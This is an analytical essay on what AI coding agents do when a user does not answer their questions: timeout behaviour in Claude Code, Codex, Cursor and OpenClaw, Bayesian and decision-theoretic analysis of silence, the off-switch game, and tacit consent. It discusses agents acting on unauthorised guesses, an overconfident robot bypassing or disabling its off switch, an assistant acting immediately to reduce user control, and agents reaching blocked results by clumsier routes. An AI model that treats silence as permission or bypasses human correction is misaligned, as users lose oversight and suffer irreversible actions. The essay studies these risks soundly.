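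The timer is still available. According to *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026), users can set it to values such as 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, and the default is "never". Claude Code reads the setting only from a user's personal settings file, not from a project's shared files. This restriction is sensible because otherwise one team member could shorten everyone else's time to answer. nocode.tech warns that the older environment variables still override the menu, so a user who set one in July and forgot might still have a timer running.

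Accounts differ on what happens when this optional timer runs out. Tsukuboshi writes that Claude Code selects whichever option is highlighted at that moment. In Alders's account of the earlier version, the harness reported to the model that nobody had answered. Anthropic may have changed the behaviour between versions, or one account may be mistaken. The difference matters because a model that receives the highlighted option as though the user had picked it might rely on that choice for the rest of the job and never mention it. If the harness reports that nobody answered, the model can flag its guess in its final report.

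### The maintainer's reasons and the users' replies

Thariq, who maintains the question tool at Anthropic, replied to Alders's article in a post on the forum Hacker News. He said he had made the change himself, apologised, and agreed that the timer should have been optional and included in the list of changes. He explained that he had made the change because people had told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He added that feedback inside Anthropic had been good.

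Alders agreed that the problem was real. He had left Claude working on a project that he hoped would run for hours, and came back to find that it had stopped early on to ask him a question.

The good internal feedback is weak evidence of how other users would respond. One user noted that people outside Anthropic are unlikely to be as well equipped for long unsupervised runs. Employees who work this way every day may also have known about the timer, while the list of changes would have been the natural place for most customers to learn of it.

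Thariq also said that he "did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate" when he built it, although it had become one for some users. One reply agreed and argued that nobody should rely on Claude choosing to ask, and that limits on what an agent can do should come from outside the model. That seems like the right design, because an agent that never asks about production gives its user no protection.

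But people adapt to how a tool behaves, whatever its designer intended. One user had built stops for human decisions into his workflow. Another mentioned Superpowers, a popular add-on for Claude Code that begins by asking questions about what the user wants to build. An unreliable safeguard can still prevent some mistakes, and these users lost part of theirs without being told. The lack of notice seems harder to defend than the timer. Several people said they would welcome the same feature as a documented option.

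Users also complained that the 60-second timer was too short. One was looking up the answer in documentation on a second screen, and Claude had continued without him by the time he turned back. A user who does this is silent because he is taking the question seriously. The short timer also causes problems for people who run several agents at once, since a second question can expire while they are reading the first.

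Users disagreed about how much damage a wrong guess does. One thought the timer was the right default, since models are good enough to choose and the user can correct them afterwards. Another objected that Claude Code doesn't save a version of the user's files before it continues, so a wrong guess could overwrite unsaved work. A third, who had once rebuilt an accidentally deleted project from the agent's chat history, replied that lost files are fairly easy to recover. Another was more worried about agents that manage a remote server or operate a browser, where actions may be impossible to undo.

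Probably the most useful suggestion was that the tool's questions about authority, missing information and preferences shouldn't share a timeout. A related complaint was that Claude had no way to mark a question as serious. A developer could let the model label each question and give serious ones a long timeout or none at all. But a model that underestimates a risk would also mislabel the question about it.

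Another user tells Claude in advance what to do while he is away. He might write that he is going to make dinner and that Claude should work on a set of tests for the next two hours, or that he wants to see results before any structural change. He reports that this usually works. Claude then doesn't have to interpret his absence.

### Timers in Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar timer. In *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a blog post from the software company Aident, Mercer (2026) traces the timer to an optional field on the tool Codex uses to ask questions. If the field is present, the application showing the question may resolve it once the stated time has passed. Users reported questions in Codex's planning mode that resolved after 60 seconds.

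Mercer's first remedy is to instruct Codex to leave the field out, which implies that the model fills it in, so the agent that asks a question can also set the deadline for answering it. His second is a hook, a small program that removes the field before the question reaches the user. The hook seems more dependable because it works even if the model doesn't follow the instruction. One participant in the Hacker News discussion claimed that OpenAI had refused to add an off switch and that some users had modified Codex's open-source code to get one.

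In Cursor, an AI code editor, users can skip an agent's question, which tells the agent to go ahead without their input. The main complaint, explained by participants in the forum thread *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, is that a timeout sends the model exactly the same text as a skip. The model therefore has no way to distinguish a user who declined to answer from one who was still typing. Participants asked for an off switch and a separate timeout message. The separate message would be easy to add, and it would let the agent ask again or at least record that it had guessed.

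Users have also lost answers. *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a bug report on a June 2026 version of Cursor, describes a user submitting answers after the time ran out. The submission failed, and the chat stayed stuck as though the model were still working. Users can resend their answers as an ordinary message, but by then the agent may have done a lot of work based on its own assumptions.

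Sometimes a software fault, rather than the user, causes the delay. In *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, Cursor confirmed a fault in which a dropped network connection left no way to deliver the answer to a question. The model could then receive a skip that no user had chosen, after an unpredictable delay. The user who reported the fault had told his agents to ignore skip messages, repeat the question as plain text and end their turn. This works because an agent that has ended its turn has no open question to time out, and the harness won't start it again until he writes.

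According to OpenClaw's *Ask user*, its question tool waits 15 minutes for an answer by default, but an agent can set the wait to anything from 30 seconds to an hour. If no answer arrives, the tool returns the status "no_answer" and the agent continues with its best judgement.

OpenClaw instructs agents to use the tool only when they are blocked on a decision that belongs to the user, but then has them make that decision themselves after 15 minutes without an answer. The tool can wait at most an hour, so an agent that asks a question at eleven at night will answer it itself by midnight, even if the user is asleep. Unanswered and cancelled questions have the same status, so the model can't tell whether the user was asleep or had dismissed the question.

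### Comparing the possible defaults

For a question about missing information, a rough calculation shows when carrying on makes sense. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent guesses wrong, $R$ the cost of putting a wrong guess right, and $W$ the cost of waiting. Carrying on is cheaper on average when

$$pR < W$$

Suppose an agent has eight hours of work to do overnight and stops at the start to ask which file format the user prefers. Waiting until morning loses eight hours. A wrong guess wastes eight hours of work and might add an hour of cleanup, so $R$ is nine hours. If the agent guesses wrong one time in four, carrying on loses 2.25 hours on average, far less than waiting. Thariq's change suited this situation. If a wrong guess would email every customer, $R$ is so much larger that waiting is better even when $p$ is small. The calculation doesn't apply to requests for permission, because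 the agent can't get permission by guessing.

Besides going ahead or waiting, an agent can drop the action that needs permission and continue with the rest of the task. On 6 November Anthropic added a Claude Code setting that refuses any action that would otherwise wait on a permission prompt, and the agent then continues its turn. This can let someone who leaves Claude running overnight get most of the work done without granting it new permissions, but the agent may leave out a step the user wanted or reach the same result by a clumsier route.

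The same release also changed the default for when Claude is pacing its own loop and finishes a round without setting the next wake-up. The harness used to schedule an extra wake-up. Now the loop ends at once unless the user has restored that wake-up.

An agent can also stop without wasting computing time. ZenML's developer guide *Human in the loop* describes an agent that saves its progress, asks a person and later resumes where it paused, with no program running in between. ZenML recommends this for steps such as posting to a live channel. The drawback is delay, which is minor if the person replies in ten minutes but serious if a deadline passes first.

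If only part of a job depends on the answer, the agent can do the rest while it waits. An agent unsure where to deploy a payment page can still write tests for it. This avoids most of the delay, as long as the agent is right about which parts don't depend on the answer. Asking every question at the start of a job would help too, because the user is more likely to be there then.

Some toolkits let the developer choose what happens when a user doesn't answer. Chainlit, which developers use to build chat applications, waits 60 seconds by default and then returns an empty answer, or an error if the developer prefers. An error stops the program unless the developer has written code to handle it. An empty answer is easier to overlook, and the program could continue without the user's decision.

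| Timeout default | Example | Cost when it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed on a guess | Claude Code 2.1.198 after 60 seconds; OpenClaw after 15 minutes | Work to redo, or harm that nobody can undo |
| Refuse the action and carry on without it | Claude Code with the November setting turned on | A missing step that the user wanted, or a worse way round it |
| Stop and wait | Claude Code since 2.1.200; ZenML's saved pause | Lost hours, and sometimes a missed deadline |
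| Continue with other work | Writing tests while the choice of server is open | Rework, if the other work depended on the answer after all |
| Ask someone else | Passing the question to a colleague on duty | A decision from someone who lacks the knowledge or authority, and possibly a breach of privacy |

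## What a user's silence tells an agent

In the email countdown example, an agent tells the user at four o'clock that it will send a customer its drafted reply at five unless she objects. By five she has not objected. She may have read the draft and liked it, or she may have spent the hour in a meeting without checking her phone. The agent can calculate how much her silence should raise its confidence in the draft, and the result depends mainly on how likely she was to see the announcement. Whether her silence also counts as consent is a separate question.

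### Bayes' rule with a user who may be absent

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

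Here the claim is that the action is acceptable to the user, and the evidence is her silence. Let $q$ be the probability that she is attending, meaning that she has seen the announcement and has time to respond. An attentive user stays silent with probability $a$ if the action is acceptable and $b$ if it isn't. An absent user is silent either way. So

$$\text{odds after silence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{qa + (1-q)}{qb + (1-q)}$$

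Suppose that at four o'clock the agent gave the draft an 80% chance of being acceptable, or odds of 4 to 1. An attentive user stays silent 95% of the time when a draft is acceptable, since she occasionally replies anyway, and 10% of the time when it isn't, perhaps because she skimmed it.

If the agent puts the chance that she is attending at 0.2, the top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 = 0.99 and the bottom is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 = 0.82. The ratio is about 1.21, so an hour of silence moves the odds from 4 to 1 to about 4.8 to 1.

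| Chance that she is attending | Odds that the draft is acceptable, after silence | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 to 1 | 97.4% |
| 0.9 | 20 to 1 | 95.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.1 to 1 | 87.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 to 1 | 82.8% |
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% |

Most of the gain in the table comes when the chance of attention is already high. Raising that chance from 0 to 0.5 less than doubles the odds, and the much smaller step from 0.9 to 1 nearly doubles them. Even at 0.9, the user's absence accounts for more than half of the bad drafts that go unchallenged.

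A harness can often do better than a general guess about whether the user is paying attention. If her phone has been offline since noon, the probability $q$ that she is paying attention is close to zero, and the agent learns almost nothing from her silence. If she opened the announcement, $q$ is much higher, though people sometimes open messages without reading them. Silence is itself weak evidence that she is away, so an agent that put $q$ at 0.5 at four o'clock should lower it to about 0.44 by five if she hasn't replied.

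Reminders help less than one might expect. An agent that sends ten and hears nothing might multiply the odds that the draft is good by 1.21 each time and arrive at 26 to 1. That would be right only if the user had an independent 0.2 chance of reading each reminder. If she is instead either away all afternoon or there the whole time, the odds after ten silences are 4.6 to 1, slightly lower than after one, because someone who was reading all ten would probably have replied by then, even about a good draft.

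The wording of the announcement affects $b$. An announcement such as "I'll deal with the Henderson email at five" gives the user no way to spot a wrong price, so she might let half of the bad drafts through. The odds after silence would then be only 7.6 to 1, even if she was certain to be paying attention. The formula also assumes that her attention is unrelated to the quality of the action, which would be wrong for an agent that attempts its most doubtful work at night, when she is less likely to be paying attention.

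### How confident the agent needs to be

Odds of 4.8 to 1 are enough to justify some actions but not others. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research assigned a value to each of four outcomes, based on whether the software acts and whether the user wants the action. Under his rule, the software should act when acting has a higher expected value than doing nothing.

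His four values reduce to two differences. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, compared with leaving it undone, and let $C$ be the harm of acting when she doesn't. The software should act if the probability that she wants the action is above

$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

In terms of odds, it should act if they are higher than $C/B$.

Suppose that sending an acceptable email saves the user ten minutes. If the email suggests a meeting time to a colleague, a mistake takes her five minutes to fix, so the agent needs odds of only 0.5 to 1 that the email is acceptable. If it quotes a price to a customer, a mistake takes her 200 minutes of apologies and renegotiation, so the agent needs odds of 20 to 1.

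| Chance that she is attending | Average gain from sending, cheap mistake | Average gain from sending, costly mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 0.2 | 7.4 minutes | −26 minutes |
| 0 | 7.0 minutes | −32 minutes |

With the less serious mistake, the agent was already confident enough to send the email at four o'clock, so the countdown made no difference. With the more serious one, the agent should send it only if the user was almost certainly paying attention. If a mistake wasted 1,000 minutes, the agent would need odds of 100 to 1, and even an attentive user's silence would not raise them that high. Her silence can change the decision only when the required odds lie between 4 to 1 and 38 to 1. If the chance that she was paying attention is 0.2, that range shrinks to between 4 to 1 and 4.8 to 1, and almost no real decision falls inside it.

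Horvitz adds the option of asking. Asking is usually a little worse than acting if the user wants the action, because it interrupts her, and much better if she doesn't. The software therefore has two thresholds for the probability that she wants the action. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. If a question takes the user $k$ minutes and always gets a correct answer, asking is better than doing nothing when the probability is above $k/B$, and acting is better than asking when it is above $1 - k/C$.

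If a question takes two minutes, the agent should quote a price without asking only when it is more than 99% sure. An attentive user's silence makes it 97.4% sure. Asking her is worth 7.7 minutes on average, compared with 4.6 for sending the email. This is a problem for the countdown, because her silence is most informative when she is paying attention, which is also when she could easily have answered a question. If she is absent, she won't answer, so the agent should hold the email until she returns.

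Horvitz built these ideas into LookOut, a program that read incoming email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to put meetings in the calendar. After training on about 1,000 messages, it estimated from the text of each email how likely the user was to want this. When LookOut asked a question and got no reply, it waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without acting, which in an agent is called failing closed. It waited longer if the user probably wanted the service, or if it detected the user saying "hmmm".

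Horvitz also points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so an agent needs to be more confident that the user wants the action before taking it. A countdown therefore works poorly when the user is deep in other work, because she is less likely to notice the announcement and more likely to resent a mistake.

### The off-switch game

The best-known formal argument that a person's decision not to intervene is informative comes from research on whether an AI system would let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a game between a human and a robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action with value $U$ to her, which may be positive or negative, and it has three options:

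- It can act at once, bypassing her, which yields $U$.
- It can tell her what it plans and wait. If she lets it go ahead, the result is $U$, and if she switches it off, the result is zero.
- It can switch itself off, which yields zero.

A rational human presses the switch only if $U$ is negative. The robot can therefore reason that if she lets it continue, the action must be good for her, and if she stops it, she has spared them both a mistake. Either way it does at least as well by waiting. The advantage of waiting over its next best option is

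$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

The two terms are the average good the human preserves by letting good actions through and the average harm she prevents by stopping bad ones. For the email, the good preserved is 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes. The harm prevented is 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute if the possible mistake is minor and 0.2 × 200 = 40 minutes if it is serious. On average, waiting therefore saves 1 minute compared with sending the email at once in the minor case, and 8 minutes compared with not sending it at all in the serious case.

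The human in this game always sees the plan and chooses whether to allow the action. Approval and a veto window are therefore equivalent in this model, even though she allows the action by saying yes in one and by saying nothing in the other.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human whose decision has nothing to do with $U$. They compare her to lightning that strikes the robot at random, and the robot gains nothing by waiting for her decision. An absent user is a simpler case because she never presses the switch. An agent that announces its plan and waits for her gets the same result as one that never announced it, but after a delay.

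In the game, the value of a countdown depends heavily on the chance $q$ that the user is paying attention. If an attentive user never makes a mistake, the countdown on the costly email is worth $8q - 32(1-q)$ minutes on average, which is better than dropping the email only if $q$ is above 0.8. With the error rates from the earlier example, $q$ has to be above about 0.9.

### What the game takes for granted

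The result depends on several premises, and an agent with a countdown may break most of them.

The human has to be good at judging what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. They also analyse a human who makes occasional errors, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting becomes

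$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu| \Pr(\text{correction})$$

$\dot{\pi}$ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value to her rises, and a correction is any time she overrides the robot's best guess. The robot does better by waiting when it is very unsure and her decisions closely follow the action's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

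An absent user misses serious errors as surely as small ones. If she is asleep, she won't catch an email that quotes a ruinous price, though someone who makes mistakes mainly over small things probably would.

The robot also has to be unsure what the human wants. A robot that is certain has nothing to learn from her and will prefer to bypass her if it thinks she might decide wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use. A countdown run by the harness at least makes an overconfident agent wait.

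Another premise is that the human and the agent want the same thing. Developers train commercial agents to complete tasks as well as to please users, and an agent that favours completing tasks might come to treat silence as a chance to go ahead. The game also assumes that attending to the agent takes the human no time or effort. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results need this assumption. The assumption is plainly false for someone who gets forty announcements a day.

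Finally, the game has one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. An email agent usually has other sources, including the user's earlier replies to the same customer. It can often learn more about the draft from these than from an hour without an objection.

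### When the agent knows something the user does not

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it scores zero:

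| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she has to decide without knowing which kind of code it is. She stops it on version 1.0, where its average value is −1, and lets it run on version 2.0, where its average value is +2.

If an assistant has legacy code and the user doesn't object, it can infer that she has version 2.0, on which legacy code fails. Her silence is therefore evidence against the action, even though she is rational, attentive and wants the files gone. If she had objected, the assistant could have inferred that the code would work.

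Garber and colleagues find that under the best joint plan, the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code. This raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.75, but the user loses the chance to stop legacy code. An assistant that maximizes her average payoff therefore gives her less control.

Telling her more solves this problem if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed. She then approves exactly the combinations that work, the average payoff rises to 2, and the assistant can always wait. Telling her only part of it is less reliable. Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, an assistant that always waits will hardly ever wait once it can send one more kind of message. Giving the user more information about her own computer can have the same effect.

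These results are about ideal players, and Garber and colleagues keep the assumptions of free feedback, a single round and, for the most part, a rational human. For an email countdown, it seems sensible for the announcement to include the draft and whatever the agent relied on, such as where it got the price. If the user can't see that the price came from last year's list, her silence may mean only that she thought the email was well written.

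### Learning from being left alone

An agent may also carry its conclusions forward. If nobody objected to its last ten emails, it could start the eleventh with more confidence.

Spencer and colleagues developed methods for robots to learn from a person's decision not to step in (*Learning from Interventions*, 2020; *Expert Intervention Learning*). A person who takes over the controls gives explicit feedback that something was wrong, while leaving the robot alone gives implicit feedback that its behaviour was good enough. Because people step in only occasionally, the implicit feedback lets the robot also learn from the long stretches in between.

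The method is much safer with a supervisor who is watching the robot than with an email user who may be out. Suppose the agent records every email that drew no objection as acceptable. With the numbers used earlier, about 2.6% of those records are wrong if the user is always paying attention, but 17% are wrong if she is paying attention a fifth of the time. In both cases, the agent's records would show no mistakes. The agent might then raise its starting estimate from 0.8 to nearly 1 and begin sending high-stakes emails without a countdown, even though the user's silence was almost no evidence that she approved.

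A developer could reduce the problem by having the agent learn from silence only when other evidence suggests the user was paying attention, such as an edit to another part of the same draft. Her corrections should count for more than her silences in any case, because she has to be awake to correct an email.

### Approval and veto in drone experiments

Automation researchers have studied how attentive people are when they can stop an action but don't have to approve it. They call a system that waits for approval "management by consent" and one that gives people only a veto "management by exception". Much of the experimental work uses military simulations in which one person supervises several drones.

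The evidence on which works better is mixed. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, review two studies by Ruff and colleagues with up to four simulated aircraft. In the first, published in 2002, people performed best and understood the situation best when the software waited for their consent. The second found no difference.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested four levels of support for one operator directing four drones against a list of targets. At the highest level, the software armed and fired weapons by itself when the rules allowed. Up to 30 seconds before each of these actions, a box appeared that let the operator veto it. This version performed best on several measures, but it also led drones to destroy more friendly targets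 by mistake.

That combination is troubling for anyone designing a countdown, because good average performance can hide the most serious mistakes. Cummings and Mitchell report signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's decision without checking it properly, among operators in the same simulation who had only a veto.

These operators had 90 to 120 minutes of training and sat at their screens for two half-hour sessions, with a $50 prize for the best performer. But they also had routes to change and messages to answer. A person at the screen can still miss a mistake, so a developer who knows that the user is present can't assume that $b$ is small.

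The study had only 12 participants, and none of its four levels had the software prepare an action and wait for approval. It therefore compares a veto with operators firing the weapons themselves, so Ruff and colleagues' work tests approval against veto more directly. Supervising four coding agents is also a different job from supervising four drones, though both require people to divide their attention in much the same way.

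### How often people stop a coding agent

Data from real use are more recent but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

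Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible and counts against the idea that people simply stop watching. Anthropic also mentions other possibilities, such as experienced users taking on harder tasks that need more input.

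Users sometimes interrupt an agent without objecting to what it is doing. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

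The larger difficulty is that we can't tell from an interruption rate how many people were watching. If every interruption is an objection and the error rates from the email example apply, a user who watches 41% of the time and supervises an agent that goes wrong in one turn in five would interrupt 9% of turns, matching the 9% figure. So would a user who watches all the time and supervises an agent that goes wrong in about one turn in twenty. The second user's silence is much better evidence that the agent did good work, but the two users would look the same in Anthropic's figures.

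Explicit approvals have the same problem. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It could be that 93% of the requests are fine and people judge them perfectly, or that 80% are fine and people approve 95% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones. In the second case, an approval raises the odds that a request is fine from 4 to 1 to only about 4.5 to 1, so the agent learns less from it than from the silence of a user with a 0.2 chance of attending. The programmer Simon Willison argued on his weblog in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click OK every few steps won't make them behave safely.

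This is his opinion, but it fits the arithmetic. Replacing a countdown with an approval button gives the agent better evidence only if people read what they approve, which seems more likely with two requests a day than with two hundred.

Anthropic collected its data from late 2025 to early 2026, before it began making automated checks the default in Claude Code. Most of the data come from sessions with a person taking part, and half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds. Users probably watch scheduled and overnight runs less closely, and the interruption figures don't cover those runs.

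On the most difficult tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These pauses are useful because a person who is no longer watching may still notice that the work has halted. But they depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

To measure attention directly, a developer would need cases where the right response is already known. An agent could occasionally announce a harmless dummy action that any attentive user would reject, such as sending a blank email to a test address, and the harness could count how often people stopped it. This would give an estimate of how often bad actions go unchallenged, which Anthropic's figures don't show. The tests would also use up some of users' attention, so they would have to be rare, and users would need to agree to them beforehand.

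## When silence counts as consent

Suppose the agent in the email example can confirm that the user has read its announcement. By the earlier arithmetic, after an hour without an objection, the probability that she finds the draft acceptable is 97.4%. Her silence is good evidence of what she thinks, but she may still not have given the agent permission to send the draft. Similarly, a man may be right that his neighbour won't mind him borrowing her ladder, but he doesn't have her permission if he takes it without asking.

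### Approving of an action and permitting it

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons defines consent as giving someone else a right to act in an area where normally only the person consenting is free to act, and taking on a duty not to interfere. He requires consent to be intentional, knowing, voluntary and expressed, though in the right setting silence can express it.

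Simmons distinguishes consent given by an act from consent as an attitude of approval, which changes nobody's rights. Whether a user likes a draft is therefore separate from whether she authorised it. A Bayesian estimate of how likely she is to approve concerns her attitude, but permission depends on what she did.

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people tacitly consent to a government by owning land in its territory or even travelling on its roads. Simmons replies that such acts may "imply consent" without being consent. They may suggest that the person would have agreed if asked, or make little sense unless she is ready to agree. They may also create a duty for another reason, such as fairness. A software company could easily repeat Locke's mistake. Someone who keeps using a coding agent after an update adds a question timer probably likes the agent, but she hasn't authorised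 whatever the timer leads to.

### Express, tacit and presumed consent

Consent is express when the person states it, as when a user taps "Send" under the agent's draft.

Tacit consent is real consent that a person gives by staying silent, and on Simmons's account it binds as fully as express consent. An agent might write in a live chat that it will move a call to four o'clock unless the user objects in the next ten minutes. If she reads this, understands that the agent will take silence as a yes, and deliberately lets the change go ahead, she has tacitly consented.

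Presumed consent means acting as though a person had agreed because she probably would. An agent that can't reach the owner of a small firm might renew its web address because she has renewed it every year. She has given no sign of agreement, so the agent should drop the presumption as soon as she objects. Philosophers do not all use the same labels. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, interprets Locke's "tacit consent" as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can overturn.

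Acquiescence means not objecting to something one knows is happening. For example, a user notices that her agent has been archiving newsletters and doesn't object. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, which would probably include her silence. The definition is proposed as part of a theory of legitimate government and seems too broad for software, since she may not have found the setting that stops the archiving.

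Standing authorisation is permission that a user gives in advance for later actions, such as an instruction to order coffee every Friday for up to $30. The user normally gives it explicitly, so the agent doesn't need to treat her silence on later Fridays as consent.

### Simmons's five conditions

Simmons's example of tacit consent is a board meeting. The chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the members have consented to the change and now have a duty to turn up on Tuesday. Simmons gives five conditions for treating silence in this way:

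1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. She has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and she knows how to do it.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely bad consequences for her.

The first three conditions rule out silence that comes from confusion. The other two rule out silence from people who were unable or afraid to object. A board that required objectors to perform a back handspring would fail the fourth condition, and a chairman who imprisoned objectors would fail the fifth. Ordinary awkwardness doesn't invalidate consent, so a member who keeps quiet because she is nervous of the chairman, or worried that he won't give her a lift to the station, has still consented.

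The table applies these conditions to three kinds of agent behaviour. The timer is the one in Claude Code 2.1.198.

| Condition | 60-second question timer | Weekly scheduled purchase | "I will send this on Friday unless you stop me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows her consent is at issue | Doubtful, since many users had no idea the timer existed | No, because nobody asks her each week | Yes, if she has read the notice |
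| Definite and reasonable time | Definite, but too short for a question that needs thought | Only if the agent gives notice before each order | Yes on Monday; probably not on Friday morning |
| She knows when it ends | Only from the countdown in the last 20 seconds | Perhaps, if she remembers the order time | Roughly, since "Friday" could mean 9 a.m. or midnight |
| Objecting is easy | Yes, if she is at the keyboard | Depends on how hard it is to cancel | Yes, if a one-word reply is enough |
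| Objecting isn't very costly | Yes | Usually, unless there is a large cancellation fee | Usually |

The 60-second timer does badly on these conditions. A ten-minute timer that the user knew about would do better, though an absent user would still fail the first condition. Even a user who met all five would have consented only to Claude choosing for her, without having selected the option herself.

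The weekly purchase may be legitimate even though the user's silence isn't tacit consent to it, because she gave permission when she set up the order. The agent has to check whether that permission covers today's purchase. If the coffee has gone up from $28 to $45, it exceeds her $30 limit, and her silence can't raise the limit because nobody has asked her about it. A separate problem is that an old instruction may have lapsed.

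The Friday notice most resembles the board meeting. A developer can satisfy most of the conditions by sending the notice on Monday, giving an exact hour in the user's time zone and accepting "stop" as a reply. But no wording can guarantee that the user reads it. If the agent is 90% sure that the user did, there is still a 10% chance that it has no permission.

A long notice period also creates a problem that the board members, with only a few seconds to speak, didn't have. Someone who reads the notice on Tuesday may decide to object and then forget. Her silence meets all five conditions, which Simmons thinks are enough in most circumstances. But she never meant to consent, and he insists that even tacit consent is intentional. Some philosophers would say she consented anyway, because they think a person can consent through inaction without intending to. Without settling this dispute, a developer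 can send a reminder on Friday morning, which would catch many of the people who forgot.

### Has a user who turned the timer on consented to what it does?

Simmons says his conditions need not hold if the person confirms that she means her silence as consent. A user who switches on a timer has arguably confirmed this in advance.

Suppose a user sets Claude Code's question timeout to ten minutes. The timeout is off by default, so she had to turn it on herself. She knows that after ten minutes Claude will carry on without her, which is what she wants, and she can turn the timeout off whenever she likes. One evening Claude asks which of two databases to use, gets no answer because she is at dinner, and picks one. Waiting all night out of respect for her wishes would have gone against the only clear instruction she had given.

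It also doesn't seem to matter that she hadn't heard of either database when she changed the setting. Simmons's examples of consent include agreeing to be governed by majority decisions and letting a friend handle one's finances. In both cases people permit decisions that nobody has made yet.

This argument seems right about the database. How far it applies beyond that case depends on what she foresaw, whether agreeing to a rule means agreeing to everything that follows from it, and whose affairs are involved.

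For silence to count as consent, the user doesn't need to have foreseen the particular choice, but she does need to have understood what kind of choice she was handing over. A timeout setting specifies only when Claude will stop waiting, and doesn't settle what it may do next. If Claude's questions had always been about file names and libraries, she may have had only those in mind. When Claude later asks whether to deploy a payment page to the live site, it is much less clear that she has already consented.

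A looser definition of consent makes it only slightly easier to count a user's silence as consent. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* gives Raz's example of a park where a notice makes entry conditional on following the rules. Visitors usually enter to enjoy themselves, not to take on obligations. Raz's definition depends on what a person believes she is doing. She can consent by an act or an omission if she believes that it will change what others may or must do, that it will have this effect because she believes so, and that observers will understand it that way. This could include a user who turned on the timer only to stop jobs from stalling. But it's hard to see how she could have believed she was permitting a live deployment if she didn't know the timer could lead to one.

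A person who agrees to majority voting has to accept votes that she loses. Similarly, a user who agrees to a rule that lets Claude act on her silence can't disown its choice of database just because she would have picked the other one. But the rule doesn't authorize every choice. A friend who looks after someone's finances may choose between two savings accounts, but would be going too far if he sold the house. It seems fair to ask whether the user set up the rule for the kind of decision Claude made, which is easier to answer if she listed the kinds it covers at the time.

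People can't give an agent authority they don't have, so an employee who isn't allowed to deploy to the live site can't authorise an agent to do it by switching on a timer.

Simmons's definition also means that people can't consent for third parties, because they can open up only their own area of freedom. The elderly man who lives alone can agree that his assistant may tell his daughter when he hasn't answered by noon, but he can't agree on her behalf to be on call every day. A manager can let an agent read her own notes, but she can't consent for her colleague to the sharing of his medical details with a scheduling service.

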